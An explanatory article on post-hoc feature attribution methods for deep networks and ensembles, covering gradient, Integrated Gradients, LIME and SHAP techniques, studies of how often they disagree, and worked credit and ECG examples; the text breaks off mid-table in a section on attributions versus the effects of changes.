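# Why post-hoc explanations can fail on deep neural networks and ensemble models

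## What is a post-hoc attribution, and what kinds of model does it have to explain?

A machine-learning model takes a set of features, such as the income and debts of a loan applicant or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a number, such as a probability of default. Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by giving each feature a score that should reflect how much it contributed to that number. An attribution is post-hoc when a separate calculation produces it after training, for a model that was not designed to provide explanations. Developers use these scores to look for mistakes in a model, and lenders can use them to give a rejected applicant a reason.

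Some models hardly need post-hoc attribution. In a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, the coefficient $\beta_i$ shows the role of feature $i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce the difference between global and local attribution. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global attribution because it describes how the model as a whole depends on the feature, while the product $\beta_ix_i$ is a local attribution because it is the amount the feature added to one prediction. A feature that matters little across a population can still determine a single prediction. Deep networks and large ensembles have far too many parameters to read this way, so a method has to construct the scores differently.

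### Baselines, surrogates and faithfulness

Even for a linear model, attribution requires a baseline, the reference input that represents a feature being absent. The baseline can be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a set of inputs, such as the training data. The score $\beta_ix_i$ implicitly uses a baseline of zero, which may have no particular meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with gender among its inputs. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data use 0 for men, but a score of −10 if the data use 1 for men and the model changes to match, even though his prediction is the same.

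Many methods aim to divide up the gap between the prediction and the baseline exactly. This property is completeness, also known as efficiency. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it for a baseline distribution $\mu$ as

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. With one baseline input $x'$, the right-hand side is simply $f(x)-f(x')$. The property matters most when the number itself has a use. If a model sets an insurance premium, a customer may want the scores to add up to the difference between their premium and the reference one.

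A list of scores can also serve as a small model in its own right. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This $g$ is a surrogate model: a simple model that imitates the complex one, either near one input or overall, and that people read in its place. Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate reproduces the outputs of the original.

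Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, which requires more than matching the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge might mistake a plausible explanation of a reoffending prediction for a faithful one. The distinction remains standard. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,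 uses it alongside a separate criterion of utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so there is always an input where the two disagree. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

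### The main methods

**Gradient.** The simplest attribution for a network is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One backward pass through the network, using the procedure that computes slopes during training, scores all features at once. Simonyan and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where the scores form a "saliency map" over the pixels.

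**Gradient times input.** Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which costs no more to compute. On a linear model it reduces to $\beta_ix_i$, the local attribution from above.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the slope at one point by the average slope along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

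$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line and averages the results. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along the line gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores, even if their internals differ. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, so its scores describe the function from input to output rather than how the network computes it.

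**Occlusion.** Here the analyst replaces a feature, or a patch $p$ of neighbouring features, with a reference value and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }p\text{ replaced}).$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. Each position of the square requires one more run of the model, but the method needs no access to the model's internals.

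**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a linear surrogate around the input. LIME first breaks the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. The scores are the coefficients of the linear model $g$ that minimises

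$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$D$ is a distance, the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight decreases with distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. With 5,000 perturbed copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest on a laptop in under 3 seconds, while explaining a prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes. They note that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear fit may be faithful there. A poor fit on the perturbed copies gives some warning of this.

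**The Shapley value.** Occlusion removes a feature while all the others stay in place, and so measures its effect in only one context. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all contexts. Suppose $v(S)$ is the profit a firm makes when only the employees in the set $S$ turn up. The Shapley value of an employee is the extra profit from adding that person, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive:

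$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

For a model, the employees become the $d$ features in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ becomes the output when only the features in $S$ are known.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the sum with a small decision tree. The tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. A quarter of the data falls in each of the four combinations of symptoms, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever raises the expected output to 40, and then learning of the cough raises it to 80. In this order, fever contributes 20 points and cough 40. Reversing the order swaps these figures, so each symptom contributes 30 points when averaged over the two orders. Lundberg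 and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points by intuition, and an even split was the most common answer, which is evidence that the attribution is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is provably the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes $v$, and, when two games are added together, gives each feature the sum of its values in the two games. Computing it from the formula requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of features. SHAP methods estimate it with less computation, and two of them appear throughout the literature.

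**KernelSHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, runs the same kind of regression as LIME on copies with missing features, but drops the penalty and uses the weights

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty copy, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all the copies included the coefficients are the Shapley values. Real programs use a sample of the copies and get an estimate.

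**TreeSHAP**, from Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of decision trees. When a split concerns a known feature, the algorithm follows the matching branch. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training data. It tracks how many subsets of each size reach each leaf, so it can handle all subsets in one pass. This reduces the running time from order $TL2^d$ to order $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. Explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

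The table shows the methods applied to the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline. The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LIME, no penalty | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 12 |
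| Shapley value, KernelSHAP | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The LIME entries are ranges because the scores depend on the width of the kernel. There are only four possible copies here. If a copy with one feature missing has weight $a$ and the copy with both missing has weight $a^2$, the fit gives each feature a score of $6/(1+a)$. With a very wide kernel, $a$ is near 1 and the scores are near 3, and with a very narrow one, $a$ is near 0 and the scores are near 6, as in occlusion.

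*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proved that all of these methods except the exact Shapley formula and TreeSHAP, which it did not cover, fit a linear model to the original in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. The gradient uses a vanishingly small region, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero, and occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off. Unsurprisingly, given these differences, the methods often disagree about the same prediction.

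### Two ways of removing a feature

The Shapley formula does not specify the model's output when some features are unknown. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the unknown features need values. One option is a fixed baseline value, but the two most common choices average the output over many possible values.

The interventional choice, which Chen and colleagues call marginal, draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

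$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the values that fill in the rest. The conditional choice draws only values that fit with what is known:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree when the features are independent, but can differ widely when the features are correlated. For example, suppose a model returns its first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, on data where the second feature always equals the first and both average zero. At the input $(1,1)$, the interventional values are 1 and 0, because changing $x_2$ alone doesn't affect the output. The conditional values are ½ and ½, because knowing either feature is enough to know the output.

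Both versions have defenders. The interventional version shows which inputs the model's formula uses, which is what a developer looking for a bug wants, but it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a heavy person's weight with a slight person's body mass index (BMI). The conditional version uses realistic cases and can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it. However, it also gives credit to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that does not take BMI as an input, yet conditional scores still rank BMI as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. They recommend choosing a version based on the question being asked, which seems right because the two versions measure different things.

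The conditional version is also much harder to compute. Few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an analyst has few cases to average and must fit another model to estimate the expectation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but then assumed independence to make the calculation practical, so KernelSHAP is interventional by default. The form of TreeSHAP described above, which weights branches by their training data, approximates the conditional version, while a later form uses a reference dataset and is interventional. A chart labelled "SHAP values" can therefore show either quantity.

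### Deep networks and ensembles

A deep network is a chain of simple functions, or layers, in which each takes the output of the one before:

$$f(x)=h_k(h_{k-1}(\cdots h_1(x))),\qquad h_j(u)=\sigma(W_ju+b_j).$$

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights $W_j$ and offsets $b_j$ learned in training, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without $\sigma$, all the layers together would amount to one linear model. Real architectures also add connections that skip layers and, in language models, attention steps that mix information between words. For language models, the features are usually tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the input. Sun lists the same families of methods for scoring tokens (perturbation, gradients, local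 surrogates and Shapley values) and includes the model's attention weights as another candidate. Other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, start at the output and pass scores back one layer at a time.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. There are four common ways to build one.

- **Bagging** trains many models of the same type, each on a different random resample of the training data, and averages them: $f(x)=\frac1B\sum_b f_b(x)$. A random forest is a bagged set of decision trees in which each split can use only a random subset of the features.
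- **Boosting** trains models one after another. Each new model, usually a small tree, fits the errors that remain, and the ensemble adds a fraction $\nu$ of its output to the running total: $f(x)=\sum_m\nu h_m(x)$.
- **Voting** takes models of different types, say a logistic regression, a forest and a network, and either picks the class with the most votes or averages the predicted probabilities.
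- **Stacking** learns the rule of combination. The predictions of the base models become the inputs of a second-level meta-model $g$, so that $f(x)=g(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x))$. The meta-model normally learns from predictions on examples that the base models did not see in training, since otherwise it would put too much trust in whichever of them had memorised the most.

When an ensemble sums or averages its members' outputs, its Shapley values are the sum or average of the members' Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses this property to handle one tree at a time. For a boosted classifier, the property applies to the raw total, before the model converts it into a probability. It does not hold for a majority vote or for a stack with a nonlinear meta-model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) classes stacking as a series of models, in which some models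 take the outputs of others as inputs. It describes any such series as inherently harder to explain than a single model.

Deep networks and ensembles are both hard to explain with a single list of scores, for related reasons. In both, an input affects the output through intermediate quantities, which are hidden-layer activations in a network and base-model predictions in a stacked ensemble. Income might raise a loan applicant's score through one base model and lower it through another, and the list would show only the net effect. Several routes can also carry the same information, as when two hidden units respond to the same edge in an image or two base models track income through different columns of the data. Cutting one route may then barely change the output. Finally, each step can create interactions, which are joint effects of two or more features that differ from the sum of their separate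 effects. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$, with a baseline of zero, the whole output is an interaction, and the Shapley value is 3 for each feature. The function $3x_1/2+x_2$ gets the same scores at the same input and baseline, although its features do not interact.

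## How often do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction, and why?

Two attribution methods can both work exactly as designed and still rank the features of a single prediction in opposite orders. A very small model is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,x_1)+0.6\,x_2.$$

Suppose $f$ is a credit score, $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Extra income raises the score only up to a ceiling of 1, while extra savings always raise it. An applicant with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ is well above the income ceiling and scores 1.6. The baseline $(0,0)$ is the average applicant, who scores 0.

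At this input the gradient is $(0,\ 0.6)$. A small change in income doesn't affect the output, so income gets a score of zero and savings rank first. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the average applicant to this one. Income is below its ceiling on the first half of the line, where its slope is 1, and above it on the second half, where its slope is 0. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the change of 2 gives income a score of 1, against 0.6 for savings. Occlusion also gives $(1,\ 0.6)$, because replacing the applicant's income with the average lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.6. The Shapley values are the same, since the effects of the two features add up and the order of adding them makes no difference. These three methods all rank income first.

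The income term is saturated at this input, meaning it contributes a lot to the output but no longer responds to small changes. Saturation is common in neural networks because they often contain functions that flatten for large inputs.

LIME can give either ranking, depending on how it samples. If it only switches features on and off, the four possible outputs (0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6) fit a linear model perfectly and the scores are $(1,\ 0.6)$ whatever the width of the kernel. LIME can also work with the feature values themselves. Suppose it draws imaginary applicants from a normal distribution around the average applicant, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, and gives more weight to those close to the real applicant. The coefficient for savings is then always 0.6, but the coefficient for income depends on the kernel width $\sigma$:

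| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Income | Savings | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Savings |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.6 | Savings |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.6 | Income |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | Income |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 0.6 | Income |

The ranking flips at a width of about 1.7. If LIME instead draws its samples from a normal distribution centred on the real applicant, more than half of them lie above the ceiling at every width, so the income coefficient stays below 0.5 and savings always rank first. None of these choices appear in the final list of scores.

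### Measuring disagreement on real models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanations disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom said they regularly encountered explanations that disagreed. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if, for example, they had different top features, ranked the features in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations agree fully.

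Four of the measures look only at the top $k$ features, meaning those with the largest scores regardless of sign. Write $T_a$ and $T_b$ for the top $k$ features of explanations $a$ and $b$. **Feature agreement** is the share of top features that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}.$$

**Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists:

$$\frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b:\ \text{rank}_a(i)=\text{rank}_b(i)\}|}{k}.$$

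**Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both:

$$\frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b:\ \text{sign}_a(i)=\text{sign}_b(i)\}|}{k}.$$

Signed rank agreement requires a feature to have the same position and sign in both explanations. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement apply to any set of features the user cares about. Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole and runs from −1 to 1. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

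In the credit example, the gradient and Integrated Gradients have a feature agreement of 0 for $k=1$, because their top features differ. For $k=2$, feature agreement rises to 1 because both lists contain every feature, but rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement is ½, because income's score is zero in one list and positive in the other.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. They used news texts, photographs and two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features of criminal defendants, which the models used to predict a risk score that US judges consult, and German Credit has 20 features of borrowers. For methods that rely on sampling, the team increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing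 much, so random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

| Model | Data | Methods | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | COMPAS, German Credit | All six | Disagreement similar to the neural network's, or weaker |
| Random forest and boosted trees | COMPAS, German Credit | LIME, KernelSHAP | Similar levels of disagreement in the two models |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | COMPAS, German Credit | All six | On COMPAS, 14 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
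| LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence | News texts | All six | Rank agreement on the top 11 words below 0.1 for most pairs |
| ResNet-18, an image network | Photographs, by segment | LIME, KernelSHAP | Rank correlation 0.90, feature agreement 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | Photographs, by pixel | Four gradient methods | Rank correlation 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

These figures should be compared with what chance would produce. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random lists would average about 0.71, so a high value means little. Rank agreement, in contrast, can understate similarity. Two lists with the same five features in nearly the same order can score 0 if one of them moves its last feature to the top and pushes the others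 down a place. When Krishna and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, agreement was higher.

For the news texts, the top 11 words are about a quarter of an average text, so two random lists would share about a quarter of their top words and match in position about 2% of the time. A rank agreement just below 0.1 is therefore poor but better than chance. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, much higher than the roughly 0.25 expected by chance.

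### Does disagreement grow with model complexity?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one and gives the methods more ways to go wrong. Their evidence is limited. Compared with logistic regression on the same data, the neural networks showed similar or stronger disagreement, but the size of the gap varied, and the networks were slightly less accurate (73% against 75% on COMPAS). The results for tree ensembles are inconclusive because trees have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. None of the six models was a stacked ensemble. The text model showed more disagreement than the tabular ones, but it also differed in its data, architecture and number of features.

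The image results suggest that model complexity is not the main cause of disagreement. ResNet-18 has the most layers of the six models, yet it produced some of the strongest agreement in the study and some of the weakest. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole segments of a photograph, while gradient methods hardly agreed when they scored single pixels. A photograph has far fewer segments than pixels, so rankings of segments can differ in fewer ways. The number of features doesn't fully explain disagreement either. On neural networks for tabular data, Krishna and colleagues saw no drastic change in disagreement between 7 features and 128, although LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods at 128.

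Model complexity adds to the disagreement between explanation methods, but they can disagree even about a linear model. For $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,10)$, the gradient gives a global attribution of $(3,1)$, while gradient times input gives a local attribution of $(3,10)$.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from US companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Because the team had picked pairs that disagreed strongly by its own measures, this result is evidence that the measures match human judgement, but it doesn't show how common disagreement is.

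When participants saw explanations disagree, they could choose one or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as a better theory or a more recent paper. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

In a further 32% of the reasons, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. This is choosing by plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it is a bad way to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who always prefers the explanation they expect would dismiss that warning.

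The study also asked participants about their everyday work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had seen explanations disagree. Seven of these 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or whichever software had the best documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. These 12 people are the 86% that Krishna and colleagues highlight. The other two said they would try to measure how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but the team recruited it through explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists at companies and universities, so typical users probably know less about how to choose.

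### Eight methods as local approximations

The proof by Han and colleagues that eight methods all fit a linear model around the input also explains why they disagree. In each case the explanation is the simple model $g$ that best matches $f$ on perturbed copies of the input $x$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random perturbation, and the distribution $\mathcal Z$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch, either between the outputs of $f$ and $g$ or between their slopes. The eight methods correspond to different choices of $\mathcal Z$ and $\ell$:

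| Method | How it perturbs the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
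| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Changes in output |
| LIME | Switches off random sets of features, with more weight on copies near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Fitting a linear model to the slopes of $f$ across a neighbourhood returns the mean slope for each feature. The linear model has only one slope per feature, while the slope of $f$ varies, and the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from the varying values. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute these averages. C-LIME fits outputs instead, but with enough samples it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, because under normally distributed noise the slope of the best linear fit equals the average slope.

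In the credit example, the slope for income is 1 below the ceiling and 0 above it, so its average is the share of the neighbourhood that lies below the ceiling. That share is 0% for the gradient, 50% for Integrated Gradients, and 84% for the version of LIME that samples the whole population with an unlimited kernel.

The framework also explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed with both in the second. The methods within each pair use similar kinds of perturbation and put their scores on the same scale.

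### The "no free lunch" theorem and a rule for choosing

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model itself is simple. Let $d$ be the worst error that even the best linear model makes somewhere in the input space:

$$d=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The error at that input is at least $d$, because no linear model has a worst error smaller than $d$.

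For incomes between 0 and 2 in the credit example, the best straight line for the income term is $0.25+0.5x_1$. It is off by 0.25 at incomes of 0, 1 and 2, so every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.25 somewhere in this range. The surrogate implied by the gradient treats the income term as a constant 1, which is exact above the ceiling but off by 1 for someone with an average income.

The theorem implies that no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood it should cover. It doesn't show that explanations are inaccurate near the input, because the bad neighbourhood may stretch far away, to cases that nobody expects a local explanation to cover. It also doesn't show that two methods must rank features differently.

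Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test they call model recovery, in which a method applied to a linear model should return that model. When the features are continuous, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the coefficients $\beta_i$, while the other five fail because they return $\beta_ix_i$. When the features are binary, adding continuous noise makes no sense, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion are the methods to use. For discrete features with more than two values, none of the eight passes in general. Among the methods that suit the data, the user should pick the one whose neighbourhood fits their purpose.

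Part of this rule rests on a real weakness of on/off methods, which compare a feature's presence with its absence and ignore the values in between. Take $f(x)=\sin(wx)$ at an input where $wx=\pi$. The output is 0 both when the feature is present and when zero replaces it, so these methods give it a score of 0, even though the output rises to 1 halfway between. The rest of the rule is more debatable. Integrated Gradients fails on linear models only because it multiplies by the input, and Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss removes the multiplication. But someone who wants to divide a particular prediction among its features needs the product $\beta_ix_i$. The rule therefore favours slopes over contributions, and whether that is right depends on what the user wants to know.

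Testing the methods to find the best one raises the same problem, because different tests favour different methods. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and then altered the features that each method rated least important. If a method is good, altering those features should hardly change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. Each test favoured the methods that perturb inputs in the same way as the test. Many other measures of faithfulness exist, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several of them on tabular data and describes users as still unclear about how to proceed.

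### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

The choice of explanation method matters in cardiology. Researchers use attributions to check whether a network uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in a medically sensible way, and to look for new signs of disease. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a network that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The network's gradient maps concentrated on the part of the heartbeat in which the main chambers recover, but another method might have highlighted a different part.

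Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, compared 12 explanation methods on networks of this kind. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a Dutch hospital, reducing each recording to a single representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, 90 in all. The networks were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Nearly all the ECGs were used for training. The team limited the test set to 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients because attribution maps take far more computing than predictions do.

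To measure similarity, Arends and colleagues smoothed each pair of maps and calculated the correlation between them across all time points and all eight leads, which are the channels of the recording. The methods fell into families:

- **Sensitivity methods.** The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed with each other more than with anything else in their family. Gradient times input did not correlate with either.
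- **Baseline methods.** This family includes Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and several SHAP variants. Correlations ran from 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, to 0.96 between two close relatives of Integrated Gradients. Gradient times input correlated moderately with this family.
- **Activation methods.** Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the activations of a convolutional layer, and guided backpropagation alters the backward pass to keep only positive signals. Correlations here were below 0.10, apart from 0.37 between guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM.

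Correlations between families were low throughout. Krishna and colleagues found much the same pattern on tabular data. It is also consistent with the account of Han and colleagues, who list guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT among the methods that do not fit a local approximation.

The study also tested each method on its own in three ways. The first test compared maps from networks that differed only in their starting weights. Most methods had average correlations between 0.41 and 0.65, with SmoothGrad highest at 0.82, though some of the differences between maps may reflect real differences between the networks. The second test replaced one network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then lose all resemblance to the original. Most did, but the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept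 some resemblance even when every layer was random.

For the third test, Arends and colleagues took the 30% of points that each method rated most important and replaced them, 1% at a time, with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours. AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, about 0.65 for the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and around 0.75 for most of the others. It was still 0.92 for Grad-CAM, so the network hardly needed the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted.

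SmoothGrad thus did best on two tests and poorly on the other. One possible reason is that its maps partly follow the shape of the heartbeat, such as its steep central spike. Such maps would look alike across networks and partly survive the randomisation, and disturbing the spike would still ruin the predictions. The third test may also have suited SmoothGrad because the test adds noise to the signal, the kind of alteration that favoured SmoothGrad in Han and colleagues' experiments.

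### Should the methods agree at all?

Explanation methods can disagree because they answer different questions, in which case their answers should differ. Han and colleagues take this view of explanations that cover different neighbourhoods, since each explanation can be accurate within its own. Arends and colleagues also accept it, and treat correlation as a measure of similarity between methods rather than of faithfulness. In the credit example, an applicant who asks what would raise their score should hear about savings, because more income would not help. If they ask why they score above the average applicant, income is the larger part of the answer. Both rankings are correct, and averaging them would answer neither question.

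The reply that explanation methods answer different questions works less well for methods that are meant to answer the same one. DeepLiftSHAP and related methods all compare the input with a baseline, but their maps differed considerably. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off and fit a linear model to the results, yet on the news texts, KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other five methods, including LIME, was only 0.113. Hardly any users have a question in mind that is precise enough to determine the kernel or baseline, though each choice could be said to define its own question. The reply also doesn't justify an explanation that fails on its own terms, such as a map of what a network has learned that looks similar after the learning has been erased.

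The reply also depends on users knowing which question they have asked. The methods produce similar-looking charts, and most of the practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues gave reasons for choosing a method that had nothing to do with the question. A lender could abuse this confusion by running several methods on a rejected application and reporting whichever one ranks the least embarrassing feature first, even though every number in the report would be correct. Choosing the question and the method before seeing any scores would prevent this.

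Taking a vote among methods would not help much, because the result depends on how many methods of each kind someone chose to run. In the credit example, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all rank income first, while the gradient and gradient times input rank savings first. Methods with similar neighbourhoods tend to agree whether or not they are right, which is also a reason to be cautious about training models so that their explainers agree.

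## Can one score per feature tell you how the model would respond to a change?

An attribution score gives a feature's share of a prediction relative to some reference, while the effect of changing that feature is the difference between the model's outputs before and after the change. In a linear model, the effect follows from the score because each feature has the same slope everywhere, but in a deep network or an ensemble it may not. People often read the scores as advice, so a rejected applicant who sees a large negative score for debt will probably conclude that less debt would improve their chances. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that confusing attributions with the effects of changes is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

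### Two models with the same scores

Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each be on (1) or off (0). One model returns 1 when exactly one feature is on, and 0 otherwise. A second, additive model returns $1-x_1/2-x_2/2$.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Exactly-one model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
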